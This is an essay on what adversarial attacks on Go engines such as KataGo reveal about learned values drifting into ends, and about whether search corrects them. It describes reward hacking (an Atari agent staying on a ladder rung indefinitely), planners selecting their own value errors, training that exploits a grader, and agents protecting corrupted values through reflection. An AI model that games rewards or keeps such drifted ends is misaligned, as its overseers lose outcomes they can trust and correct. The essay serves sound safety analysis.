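# What attacks on Go engines show about values that drift in training, and about trusting deliberation to correct them

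## The question and the ideas it needs

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A Go engine is a program that plays it. The strongest engines learn by playing millions of games against copies of themselves, and they overtook the best humans around 2016. In March of that year AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. KataGo, a later engine that anyone can download, is stronger than AlphaGo. In 2022 it lost to an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, as Gleave, McLean and colleagues recount in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023).

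The winning method came from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), in which Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program lures KataGo into losing a large ring of stones. It won 72% of its games even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, yet it loses to most amateurs. Researchers call such a program an adversarial policy, and they call the system it is trained to beat the victim. The program exploits a blind spot, a class of situations that a strong system consistently misjudges.

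People who think about the safety of advanced AI disagree over what to make of this. An AI that learns by trial and error picks up judgments about what is worth having along with its skills. Those judgments can drift, meaning that they shift during ordinary training with no attacker involved. A common reassurance is that a capable AI will deliberate, or spend extra computation before it acts, and that this will catch the bad judgments. KataGo looks like a counterexample to some people, because it examined ten million positions and still fell into the trap. Others answer that somebody had to use a great deal of computing power to search for that trap, whereas values drift without anyone searching for the AI's mistakes.

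Readers commenting on the online version of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* disagreed widely about how much the attack matters. One called it "a curiosity at best" and expected further training to remove it. Another replied that Go had only ever been an illustration, and that failures of this sort come with deep learning in general, including in places where they would matter a great deal. A member of the research team recalled that about half the people who offered an opinion beforehand thought such a weakness very unlikely to turn up, while the other half thought it so obvious that there was no point in demonstrating it. That argument was mostly about how robust neural networks are. Drawing conclusions about an AI's values takes some further steps, which require an understanding of how the engine works.

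### How the engine learns

KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Its central component is a neural network with two outputs. Given a position, the *policy* assigns a probability to each legal move without looking ahead. The *value estimate* is a number from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win) that estimates how well the game will go from there.

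Before each move the engine *searches*. It follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, uses the network to estimate that position's value, and updates the average value of every move on the line with that estimate. Each such pass is one *visit*. The engine chooses the next line using the probability the policy gave a move before the search began (its *prior*), the move's average value so far, and how few visits it has had. The search therefore starts with the moves the policy rated most probable and shifts to others if the values it finds are low.

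Suppose the policy gives a capture 60% and a quiet defensive move 5%. Most early visits go to the capture. Then the search finds a reply that makes the capturing side lose a whole group, the capture's average evaluation drops, and more of the visits go to the defence. After 800 visits the defence might have 600 of them, so the engine plays it even though the policy favoured the capture.

Training turns this into a lasting improvement. Once the game is over, the network adjusts in two ways. The policy moves toward the shares of visits that the search produced, so that next time it will propose the defence straight away. The value estimate moves toward the actual result. Silver and colleagues write the quantity that training reduces as

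$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here *z* is the result of the game and *v* is the value estimate, so the first term penalizes wrong predictions of who wins. The second term penalizes a policy **p** that departs from the search's distribution over moves, **π**. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The improved network guides the next round of searches. Training starts from random play and repeats this cycle. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo's main run played 4.2 million games in 19 days.

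The policy gets a better training signal than the value estimate does. Every full search gives the policy a detailed target, while a whole game gives the value estimate one noisy bit, won or lost. The search depends on that estimate because the engine has no other way to judge whether an unfinished line is good. According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), the cycle improves the policy as long as the value estimates used in search are accurate enough.

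The comparison with human thought is older than the attacks. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed much the same loop for the board game Hex. They likened the network to intuition and the search to conscious reasoning, which can correct a poor intuition by looking ahead. In their experiments, the search also depended heavily on the network. A search guided by the trained policy won 97% of its games against the same search without it, while doubling the amount of unguided search gave a win rate of only 56%. So an engine's deliberation is not an independent check on its intuitions, because they guide which moves it examines and how it evaluates the resulting positions.

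### How a means comes to have a stored value

Money, information and access are worth having mostly for what they lead to. According to *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025), the idea that resources and power are generic instruments, useful for almost any end, comes from Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. An agent could work out how useful money is each time by listing what it might buy and what each purchase might lead to. But the number of possibilities grows very quickly, and Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review of research on animal and human choice, point out that such planning soon exceeds what attention and working memory can hold.

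Remembering the answer takes less computation. In the standard model that Dolan and Dayan describe, a learner keeps a running prediction of how well things will go from each situation and corrects it by comparing it with the prediction one step later. This spreads value backwards. If something good happens in an office, being in the office gains value, then the doorway that leads there does, and after enough visits so does the path to the doorway. The path eventually has a high value of its own, which the learner can act on without considering the office. This is a *cached value*, a stored judgment that something is worth having, which the learner uses without working out again what it leads to.

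The drawback of the shortcut is that the stored number reflects the past, so when the world changes, the number stays the same until the learner runs into the consequences. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) retell the case of a professor who walks to the entrance he has used for years, although he knows it has just closed for renovation. He reaches the barrier, realizes his mistake and goes round to an open door.

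Smarter agents still benefit from caching. KataGo's value estimate is a cached value on a large scale, and most of the engine's strength comes from having a good one. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished online dialogue about goals in AI systems, one participant argues that becoming more capable largely consists in storing more useful computation. The other agrees that caching is very useful but says it helps least with obstacles nobody has met before, which a system able to do original research has to plan its way past all the time. The first view implies that advanced AI will run largely on stored judgments, while the second implies that it will review those judgments fairly often.

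### A mistaken estimate and a changed end

The professor at the closed door had a *mistaken estimate*. His stored judgment of the doorway was out of date, but his end was still to get to his office, so he could correct that judgment when he met the barrier.

A *terminalized value* is a cached value that began as a means and that the agent now pursues as an end. A professor with one would want to go through that particular doorway for its own sake, so the open door round the corner would not satisfy him.

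Something close to this has happened in a video game. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) discusses an agent that Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must get past a ladder to reach a key. The agent's reward came from a model of human judgments, and people tend to approve of progress. The model therefore rewarded the agent for reaching the top of the ladder, which is only a step towards the key. Finishing the level would have ended these rewards, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

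Marklund and colleagues reduce the problem to three states: a waiting state with a reward of 0, an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and a goal state with a large reward that sends the agent back to waiting. Suppose the goal reward is 100 and the agent has a one in a hundred chance of leaving the waiting state each turn. An agent that keeps cycling through the states averages about 0.97 per turn. Now suppose the reward function is slightly wrong and gives the intermediate state 5, a twentieth of the goal reward. Under this faulty reward, cycling averages about 1.03 per turn, while staying in the intermediate state gives 5. The agent therefore stays there and receives a true reward of −1 every turn, the worst possible result. They prove that in this setting any fixed degree of confusion between a state's reward and its value, however slight, has the same effect if the goal reward is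 large enough and the chance of leaving the waiting state is small enough.

The proof covers only this toy world, though the researchers expect the problem to be more widespread. A more important limit for drift is that in both the model and the video game, people gave the agent a reward that already confused a means with an end. The two examples show how much damage that confusion can do, but not whether a learner would develop it by itself.

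Looking further ahead can help an agent correct a mistaken estimate, because it still has its end to check the estimate against. A terminalized value has become an end itself, so the same check finds no error. If an agent wants to be on the ladder, searching more deeply will make it better at staying there. The *Context-dependent consequentialism* dialogue illustrates the same contrast with an AI doing research, which training has nudged toward one scientist's style of work. If the nudge is a habit, the AI may notice after some months that certain kinds of ideas never occur to it, and go out of its way to look for them. If the nudge changed a goal, the AI would probably keep the style even after discovering that it interferes with other things it wants.

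It can be hard to tell from the outside whether behaviour comes from an old habit or a changed end. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* describes a smoker who resolves to quit after a diagnosis of lung disease but still finds cigarettes hard to resist, because the old cached values continue to influence behaviour. Smoking has not become this person's purpose in life. Behaviour that outlasts its reason therefore does not by itself show that an end has changed, and knowing that a habit is bad does not always break it.

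KataGo lost because it wrongly estimated whether its stones were safe. The rules of Go determine who wins, and training doesn't change them. Anyone who wants to use Go as evidence about terminalized values has to explain how a lesson about mistaken estimates carries over to values.

### The two questions

Does a failure that someone found by attacking a system tell us anything about how learned values drift when nobody is attacking?

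Those who think so point out that KataGo's blind spot existed before the attack, since Wang and colleagues trained their attacker against a fixed copy of the engine. The blind spot had survived millions of training games against an opponent of equal strength, under exact rules and with a clear result every time. An AI's judgments about money or influence will get slower and much vaguer feedback. If errors this large survive in Go, more should survive in those judgments, and an agent that acts in the world for long enough will run into some of them even without an attacker.

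The reply is that an attack shows the worst case out of an enormous number. Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, and the attacker steers toward the few where the engine plays worst. Wang and colleagues themselves remark that self-play will tend to have found the easy exploits already, which suggests that the remaining ones are hard to find by chance. Drift would happen on-distribution, in the situations that come up regularly in training, where training keeps correcting mistakes. The strength of this reply depends largely on how many blind spots there are. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online essay, suggests that KataGo may have nearly the right concepts with one or two bugs, or it may have so many miscalibrations that a new exploit can always be found. An agent could go a lifetime without meeting one or two bugs, but it could hardly avoid them all if there were that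 many.

The other question is whether misaligned values would appear first where search looks least.

The training loop gives a reason to expect this. The policy learns from search visits, so a move that search passes over gets no correction. Wu saw a small instance while building KataGo. The engine adds random noise to its priors so that it will sometimes try unexpected moves, but if a good move's first evaluation happened to be bad, search then left it alone and the move could go undiscovered. Wu responded by forcing extra visits. Nobody forces an AI to reexamine the judgments that seem too routine to think about, so those would keep whatever slant training had given them.

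However, KataGo's errors do not seem to come from too little search. *Adversarial policies in Go* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) includes positions in which KataGo still missed the correct move after a billion visits. A search that relies on a faulty value estimate can examine the right moves at length and still repeat the estimate's error. The means most likely to be terminalized, or turned into ends, are presumably those an agent's plans use constantly, such as money and access. In that case, the error would arise within the agent's most careful thinking and would look like ordinary good planning.

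## What a failure found by optimization proves

### How a flaw arises and how someone finds it

Wang and colleagues attacked a fixed copy of KataGo, so the attack found the engine's misjudgment of large rings of stones but did not cause it. The misjudgment must have come from KataGo's own self-play.

Attacks on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, follow the same course. The online essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes how training adjusts a network until it seems to make few mistakes. An attacker then applies the same kind of optimization to the pictures and finds some that the network gets badly wrong. The attack reveals errors that training produced.

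People who take the Go attack as a warning are therefore right that ordinary training can leave a large error in a very strong system. However, finding a failure proves only that at least one exists, not how often the system would run into it without an attacker. The attack also could not show drift, because it tested a fixed network from one point in KataGo's training. More training might have improved that network's judgment or made it worse.

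### Worst cases and ordinary rates

The worst-case error is the largest error in any situation that somebody could bring about. The average error weights each situation by how often it comes up. A system can do very well on average and terribly in the worst case, because rare situations barely affect the average.

How far a good average protects a system depends on how much its circumstances change. Let *p*(*s*) be how often a situation *s* comes up under ordinary conditions and *q*(*s*) how often it comes up under new ones. Let *F* be the set of situations in which the system fails. If *C* is the largest ratio of new to old frequency for any situation, then

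$$q(F)=\sum_{s\in F}q(s)\;\le\;C\sum_{s\in F}p(s)=C\,p(F),\qquad C=\max_s\frac{q(s)}{p(s)}$$

If no situation becomes more than ten times as common as before, failures cannot become more than ten times as common either.

If a flaw appears in one in a billion situations, the chance that it appears at all in a million uses is about 0.1%. If conditions change and *C* is 10, the chance is still at most about 1%. But an attacker who knows how to steer the system into the flaw might succeed 97% of the time, which was the success rate of one version of the attack on KataGo. For that attacker, *C* is at least 970 million. So ordinary use might almost never reveal a flaw that an attacker can exploit 97% of the time.

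This is the best argument for discounting the Go attack as evidence about drift, but it has gaps. One is that *C* can be enormous even when a change looks trivial, and it is infinite if the new conditions include a situation that never came up before. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that an image classifier got 57% of pictures with heavy random noise right, but only 10% after the same noisy pictures went through ordinary JPEG compression. People can hardly see the difference, and nobody had chosen the pictures to cause mistakes.

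Another gap arises because an agent's own choices affect which situations it meets. In studying how errors build up in approximate planning, Rémi Munos used a ratio that researchers call a concentrability coefficient. It compares how often an agent could visit a situation, under any sequence of policies it might follow, with how often that situation appeared in the data behind its value estimates. When the coefficient is large, small average errors in those estimates can lead to large losses. An agent that learns to seek out money will spend more time in situations that involve money, so the frequencies in its old data will be a poor guide to how often it meets them.

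The bound also assumes that the system stays the same, whereas drift changes it. A flaw that rarely comes up does little harm, but training has few chances to correct it, which is probably how KataGo's blind spot survived. Training corrects common flaws more, provided that the feedback reveals them. The feedback may not reveal that a means has turned into an end. If getting money nearly always led to something good during training, an agent that wants money for its own sake would have behaved the same as one that wants it for what it buys, and earned the same rewards. Training would then have no error to correct, however often the situation came up.

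### Ordinary errors and the errors near them

Work on image classifiers gives some reason to doubt that errors only an attacker can find lie far from the inputs a system normally receives.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, introduces a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3, and a network has to decide which sphere the point is on. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. The researchers then searched for errors by moving along the sphere from random starting points, and they found some close by. On the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error was 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25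 apart.

They proved that this has to happen whenever a system gets a small fixed share of the points wrong. If *p* is the system's accuracy on the inner sphere, *n* is the number of dimensions and *d*(*E*) is the average distance from a random point to the nearest error, then

$$d(E)\le O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so an accuracy of 99% becomes about 2.3. The bound comes from the geometry of the sphere, where errors are farthest from everything else when they all lie in a cap around one pole. On a three-dimensional sphere, a cap that covers 1% of the surface begins 98% of the way from the centre to the pole. But nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. In 500 dimensions, a 1% cap begins only about 10% of the way to the pole, so most points on the sphere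 are near the cap.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to drift. They took a simpler network, in which 500 coefficients show exactly whether it makes any errors, and started it with every coefficient in the correct range. They then trained it in the ordinary way, with no attacker. Its average loss, the quantity that training reduces, kept falling, but its worst-case loss rose steeply, and within 1,000 training steps the researchers could find errors. Training had introduced flaws into a network that began with none, because it optimized the average score rather than correctness on every input. Such damage is not inevitable, since the same kind of network reached a perfect solution from scratch when trained on a stream of 50 million points, though not when it had only a million.

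Ford and colleagues looked for the same connection in real pictures. They added random noise to an image, measured how often a classifier then got it wrong, and asked how near to the original image the closest error should be. The answer is simple for a linear model, whose errors all lie on one side of a flat boundary. If noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ, the nearest error lies at a distance of

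$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, that distance is about 0.23. The small colour pictures in their experiments consist of 3,072 numbers each, and noise of that strength moves such a picture a distance of about 5.5. The nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Neural networks are not linear, but most of the researchers' measurements on several networks were close to this prediction. In the cross-sections they drew, errors from random noise and errors from a deliberate attack belonged to the same connected region, and the attack had found the part of it closest to the original picture.

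So an error that takes an attack to find can belong to a larger group of related errors, some of which would occasionally turn up in ordinary use. This supports seeing the Go attack as a warning, but the support is limited in several ways.

If a system makes mistakes at a noticeable rate, most inputs will have a mistake close by. The argument from Go needs the reverse inference, from a successful attack to a noticeable rate of mistakes. That inference doesn't hold, because an attack succeeded against the network that made no errors in 20 million trials.

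The proofs also depend on unusually even distributions, such as points spread uniformly over a sphere or random noise around a picture. For images of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues described a set of errors that covered 1% of the images but lay at an average distance of about 6.6 from them. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had its errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The geometry of the digits allows a much more robust classifier than training produced, so it cannot explain why the network's errors were so close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise concludes that the sphere result alone probably does not explain practical attacks. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that produces a classifier robust to small changes even on the spheres, although it is very hard to train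 a standard network to do this. Such a classifier is consistent with the theorem, which only constrains systems that make errors.

Training a network to resist attacks can even make it less robust to some ordinary changes in its input. In experiments by Ford and colleagues, a classifier trained against attacks also got better at handling noise and blur. But on pictures with severely altered contrast, its accuracy was 55%, compared with 85% for the network with ordinary training.

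Go resembles these models even less. A picture can shift slightly in any direction, but a Go position changes by whole moves, and an opponent chooses half of them. Two positions that differ by one stone can have opposite winners. There is also no agreed measure of distance between two judgments about the worth of money. The general lesson of the sphere experiments carries over, though the particular distances do not. A very low measured error rate can coexist with many errors, and ordinary training can add to them.

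### When the agent does the selecting

The situations considered so far either arise on their own or are picked by an attacker. A planning agent falls in between. Nobody is trying to fool it, but it compares possible plans and carries out the one that looks best. A plan can look best because it is good or because the agent has overestimated it, so choosing the highest estimate favours both good plans and overestimated ones.

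James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Suppose an agent has *n* plans that are all equally good. Its estimate of each plan is off by a random error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average. However, the agent picks the plan with the largest error. The chance that all *n* errors are below some number *x* is Φ(*x*)ⁿ, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single one is. The expected error of the chosen plan is therefore

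$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i\le n}\varepsilon_i\Big]=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\frac{d}{dx}\,\Phi(x)^n\,dx$$

This comes to about 1.5 for 10 plans, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million. More deliberation of this kind makes the agent more wrong about the plan it chooses, though the error grows slowly.

In this form the curse does little harm. All the plans were equally good, so the agent loses nothing by its choice, though the result disappoints it. If the plans' true worth also has a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 100 will appear about 3.5 better than average, and about half of that is real. The agent does better by comparing 100 plans than by taking the first one, as long as it discounts the estimate.

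Blind spots are more dangerous because their errors are large. Suppose one plan in every 1,000 runs into a blind spot that adds 10 to its estimate. An agent that compares 10 plans has a 1% chance of finding such a plan. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is close to certain. An agent that finds one will almost always choose it, because ordinary errors rarely exceed 4 or 5.

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant name these cases separately in their classification of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it. They call the mild disappointment *regressional*, because choosing by an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. The plans that run into a blind spot are *extremal*, because choosing very high scores leads to cases unlike those in which the measure used to work. The *adversarial* variant requires another agent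 that exploits the measure for its own goal. By these definitions, an agent misled by its own planner is an extremal case, however much the result resembles an attack.

The frequency bound lets us compare the planner with the other two cases. If an agent draws *n* plans from its usual range and takes the best-looking one, any given plan is at most *n* times as common among its choices as among its ideas, so *C* is at most *n*. Suppose the flaw with a frequency of one in a billion is a type of plan that the agent always overrates. If the agent acts on the first plan it thinks of, it has a 0.1% chance of choosing a plan of that type at least once in a million decisions. If it compares 1,000 plans before each decision, the chance rises to about 63%.

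Search that builds a plan step by step can concentrate on a flaw much faster. An agent that picks the best of 10 options at each of nine steps examines only 90 options, but it can make one particular plan up to a billion times as common. That would require its value estimates to rise at every step toward the flaw. How often this happens in real systems depends on the particular system, and theory alone can't determine it.

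Training can select for errors as well. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a report by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, considers methods in which one AI system grades another. Training strengthens whatever gets high grades, including behaviour that exploits the grader's mistakes, so the "adversary" may be just the procedure that adjusts the weights. The report roughly rates this risk as high where a system learns from a learned reward, and low to medium where it copies human examples. The agent on the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge* learned from such a reward model. Drift by definition involves no attacker, but it isn't necessarily random, because training will push a system toward any errors in the reward that raise its score.

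### Whether a planner counts as an adversary

If an agent's own planner can find its blind spots, perhaps AI designers should make the agent's values able to withstand an attack even when they expect no attackers. People debated this at length in an online forum thread, *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* The questioner was responding to John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had argued that a rough stand-in for what people want will break down under heavy optimization. The questioner accepted that a public chatbot has to withstand attacks, because some of its users attack it, but argued that imagining an AI that works to defeat its own safeguards assumes its designers have already failed, and asked where the pressure would come from otherwise.

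One commenter answered that it would come from the agent's planner. The commenter described an agent that searches much as KataGo does, but with separate networks to propose actions, predict their consequences and assign value to the results. Suppose its designers want diamonds, but the value network also gives a high score to "Liemonds", a hypothetical kind of fake diamond that is far easier to make. An agent that searches for the highest score will make a great many Liemonds, although no part of it wants to deceive.

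A critic replied that this misdescribes how a sensible agent would use a planner. Such an agent chooses what to think about as well as what to do. It uses its planner to find a way to get diamonds, just as a person plans a route to a bar, and it has no reason to search for whatever would produce the largest number in its value network. Training rewarded the steps that lead to diamonds and never the different steps needed to make Liemonds, so the agent is unlikely to think of making them. Looking for oddities in its own values would also be a poor way to get diamonds.

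The critic and the commenter hardly disagree about engines like KataGo. When the commenter asked about an agent that runs a tree search and takes the action with the highest expected value, the critic accepted that this design optimizes its value function. The critic's objection applies to agents that govern their own thinking, which Go engines don't do. If the critic is right, the failures of Go engines are weaker evidence about such agents than they seem.

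The critic's best example was a program that generates 10,000 realistic images, from which a face classifier picks the five it scores highest. The critic would bet that all five would be faces. Strange patterns that fool the classifier may exist, and may score higher than faces, but a program that generates realistic images will hardly ever produce one. The commenter largely accepted this. Choosing one image in 10,000 applies only about 14 bits of selection (each bit halves the number of candidates), so the method is safe if reaching a pattern that fools the classifier takes more than that.

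The disagreement is now partly about the size of the ratio *C*, which compares how rare the misleading plans are among those the agent thinks of with how strongly it selects among them. An agent can tolerate a flawed sense of value if it considers a few familiar plans, but not if it searches very widely.

They still disagreed about how rare misleading plans would be. The commenter expected a capable agent to think of them, since part of being capable is inventing things it has never seen. Nikola Tesla had never seen a three-phase motor before he designed one. Someone who wants to save lives may consider freezing people's heads so that a computer can run their minds later, even though this is nothing like the rescues that taught them to value saving lives. The critic expected learning to make misleading plans rarer. An agent that looks for diamonds finds mostly diamonds, so its ideas become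 more likely to lead to diamonds and less likely to lead to anything else.

That depends on the agent continuing to get feedback that separates the two. The commenter pointed out that when people mark a result as bad, the correction may change the value network but not the habit of trying loopholes. If the agent finds a new loophole every 100 training steps and people take 50 steps to close it, the habit keeps getting rewarded. The critic thought the habit would still lose ground to honest methods that earn rewards steadily. Neither had an experiment to settle it. Both agreed that a capable agent's values would have to keep up with the rest of it. The commenter warned against letting an agent keep learning from tasks whose results nobody can judge, and those include much of what people hope advanced AI will do.

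Another participant offered humans as proof that an agent can function without perfectly robust values. Human values would not withstand every possible attempt to exploit them, but people manage because they do not spend their time looking for the most extreme errors in their own thinking. The participant added that some inputs make ChatGPT misbehave, but it does not steer itself toward them, so most users never see the effect. This shows that agents can function without perfectly robust values when they consider few plans and live among people who can correct them, conditions that may not hold for a powerful AI. Humans are also a discouraging example because their values drift even without an adversary. John Stuart Mill remarked in the nineteenth century that people come to desire money for itself.

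Some of the disagreement goes away once one specifies which part of a system has to be robust, and how robust. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* treats flaws in the systems that train or check an AI as the most worrying, because these can corrupt its values. An AI with good values would not necessarily be dangerous just because others could sometimes trick it, particularly if it could repair itself. The paper also sets a modest standard, under which the problem would be solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if it remained permanently possible to trick them into giving up 10% more in a trade.

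The problem with applying the critic's reply to drift is that reflection protects the values an agent already has. An agent that thinks about its own thinking has good reason to avoid anything that only seems to satisfy those values. But Liemonds are a mistake only to the people who wanted diamonds. If training has already left an agent valuing both, careful reflection would lead it to protect the value it places on Liemonds too.

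## Which errors search can correct and which it never examines

### How search divides its visits

Deliberation can't correct a bad judgment unless it examines the right alternative. In engines like KataGo, one formula decides which moves search examines. Researchers call it PUCT. From a given position, search next visits the action *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

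Here *Q*(*a*) is the average value that search has found so far for move *a*, and *P*(*a*) is the prior that the policy assigns to it. *N* is the total number of visits from this position, and *n*(*a*) is the number that went to *a*. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. It rises slowly as total visits grow and drops whenever the move itself gets a visit. The constant *c* sets the bonus's weight, and Wu used 1.1 for KataGo. A move with no visits has no average yet, so the engine uses a default score, which in KataGo is normally the average value of the current position minus up to 0.2.

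Suppose *c* is 1 and only two moves matter. One is a decoy, with a prior of 0.9 and an average value of 0.6. The other is the best move, but the policy gives it a prior of only 0.001, and its default score is 0.4 until search examines it. Nearly all the visits go to the decoy at first, so *n* for the decoy is about equal to *N*. The best move gets its first visit once

$$0.4+0.001\sqrt{N}\;>\;0.6+0.9\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N}$$

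That happens after about 42,000 visits, or about 570 if the prior is 0.01. AlphaZero made 800 visits per move in training, which is enough to find the move with a prior of 0.01 but far too few with the lower prior.

After the best move's first visit, the network's value estimate determines how soon the search returns to it. Suppose the move is really worth 0.8. If the network returns 0.8, the move gets almost every visit from then on. It overtakes the decoy after about 84,000 total visits, and the engine plays it. If the network wrongly returns 0.2, the move gets its second visit only after about 640,000 total visits. If every later visit also returns 0.2, the move gets just seven of the first ten million visits.

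So a wrong prior delays the discovery of a good move, whereas a wrong value estimate makes the discovery useless when it comes. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) explains this difference more generally. It proves that the shares of visits under the PUCT rule stay close to the solution of a simpler problem:

$$\bar{\boldsymbol\pi}=\arg\max_{\mathbf y}\Big[\mathbf q^{\top}\mathbf y-\lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(\mathbf p,\mathbf y)\Big],\qquad \lambda_N\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt N}$$

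The vector **y** gives each move's share of the visits, **q** lists the moves' estimated values, and **p** lists their priors. The first term favours moves with high estimates. The second penalizes departures from the prior, where KL measures the size of the departure and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Search therefore balances the value estimates against the prior. The prior's weight shrinks as visits accumulate, falling to about a tenth with a hundred times more search, but nothing in the formula reduces the weight of a wrong value estimate.

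More search can even replace a correct move with a wrong one. Suppose the policy gives the best move a prior of 0.9 and the decoy 0.1, but the network estimates the best move's value at 0.2 and the decoy's at 0.6. Without search, the engine would play the best move. With search, according to the formula, that move's share of the visits falls to about 8% after 800 visits and 0.07% after ten million. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes a real case, in a game small enough to check every position, where AlphaZero's policy picks a winning move but its value estimate predicts a loss.

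### Errors that more search repairs

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that follows AlphaZero's design. They read out the moves that its policy network favours at each stage of its internal computation. In 8,648 puzzles, the network favoured the winning move at an intermediate stage but a different move in its final output. The winning move usually involved a sacrifice, and the network tended to replace it with a quiet move. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal signals to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. They conclude that a learned preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games, was overriding the solution.

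This is an error in the prior. The value estimates were mostly right, since in 97% of the puzzles the network rated the position after the winning move above the position after its own choice. Search should therefore correct the error quickly, and it did. The engine solved none of the puzzles with a single visit, by construction, but it solved 53.7% with 8 visits, 92.0% with 128 and 99.1% with 2,048.

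With Leela's training settings, search missed the solution in only 49 puzzles. Most of these failures came from errors in the value estimate. The network rated the position after the winning move as lost, so search hardly visited it. The researchers had kept only puzzles in which the network found all the later moves once it was given the first. This favours positions that the network largely understood, so 99% probably overstates how often search corrects errors in the prior generally.

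Search can also overcome a wrong value estimate if the error covers only a few positions. The estimates become accurate again a few moves later, and they gradually outweigh the wrong ones in the average. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a Go problem in which Black has to let White capture some stones and then capture White's in return. The network misjudged which side was winning in several positions, and gave one of them a value of 0.99 for White, almost a certain win. The search still corrected its averages and solved the problem. The researchers suspect that such patterns were too rare in training for the network to have learned them.

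Search has more trouble correcting a wrong estimate when a whole region of positions shares it. Wang and colleagues report that KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until about one move before it lost its ring of stones. A search that stops short of the capture therefore gets the same wrong estimate at almost every position it examines. A KataGo developer, commenting on the online essay *Beyond the Board*, contrasts this with the "gift" attack, in which the engine's policy and value estimate also fail, but only for two or three moves, so search corrects the error more easily. The difficulty depends on how far search has to go to get past the mistaken estimates, which a count of visits doesn't measure.

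### When the final standard is wrong

A wrong prior and a wrong value estimate are both mistakes about how a game will go, and the rules of Go can expose them. When a line of moves reaches the end of the game, the engine can count the points instead of estimating the result. Most lines that search follows in the middle of a game stop long before that. But the rules determine the result of every training game, however badly the network judges a ring of stones. Positions near the end therefore have reliable estimates, and training gradually passes these back to earlier positions.

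Deliberation about values may have no such outside score. Suppose an agent's goal is to feed people, and it has learned that 100 coins usually buy ten meals, so it stores a value of 10 for holding 100 coins. It then considers a plan that would leave it with 100 coins where nobody sells food. The stored value makes the plan look as good as ten meals. If the agent thinks the plan through to the end, it will notice that nobody eats and lower the score to 0.

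Now suppose the agent has come to value the coins for their own sake. It can think through the same plan just as carefully and foresee just as clearly that nobody eats. But it will still score the outcome at 10, because it will have 100 coins at the end.

Extra search affects the three errors differently. It reduces the influence of a wrong prior in proportion to the square root of the number of visits, and it corrects a wrong value estimate once it gets past the positions that share the mistake. It does not change a wrong final standard. KataGo's failure shows how persistent a wrong value estimate can be even when an exact outside score exists, but it is not direct evidence about wrong standards.

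Deliberation about values can work better than the comparison suggests. An agent usually has several ends, and by thinking a plan through it may find that hoarding coins interferes with something else it wants. It then learns what it gives up by hoarding, but not that its love of coins is a mistake. Deliberation can help more if the agent treats its own values as a fallible guess about something outside it, such as what its designers intended. A value that began as a means then becomes a mistaken estimate again, and evidence can correct it. This works only if the agent can get such evidence and if training has left its deference to outside evidence intact.

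### Neglect in training and neglect when acting

Search may leave errors it could correct because it never examines them. If this happens in training, the error stays in the network, and if it happens when the agent acts, the error can affect a decision. Either can happen without the other. Leela's preference for safe play went uncorrected in positions that, Sandmann and colleagues think, almost certainly never arose in its training, but the engine detected the error as soon as it searched those positions. Conversely, an experienced driver may brake without deliberating, but long practice has already corrected the habit.

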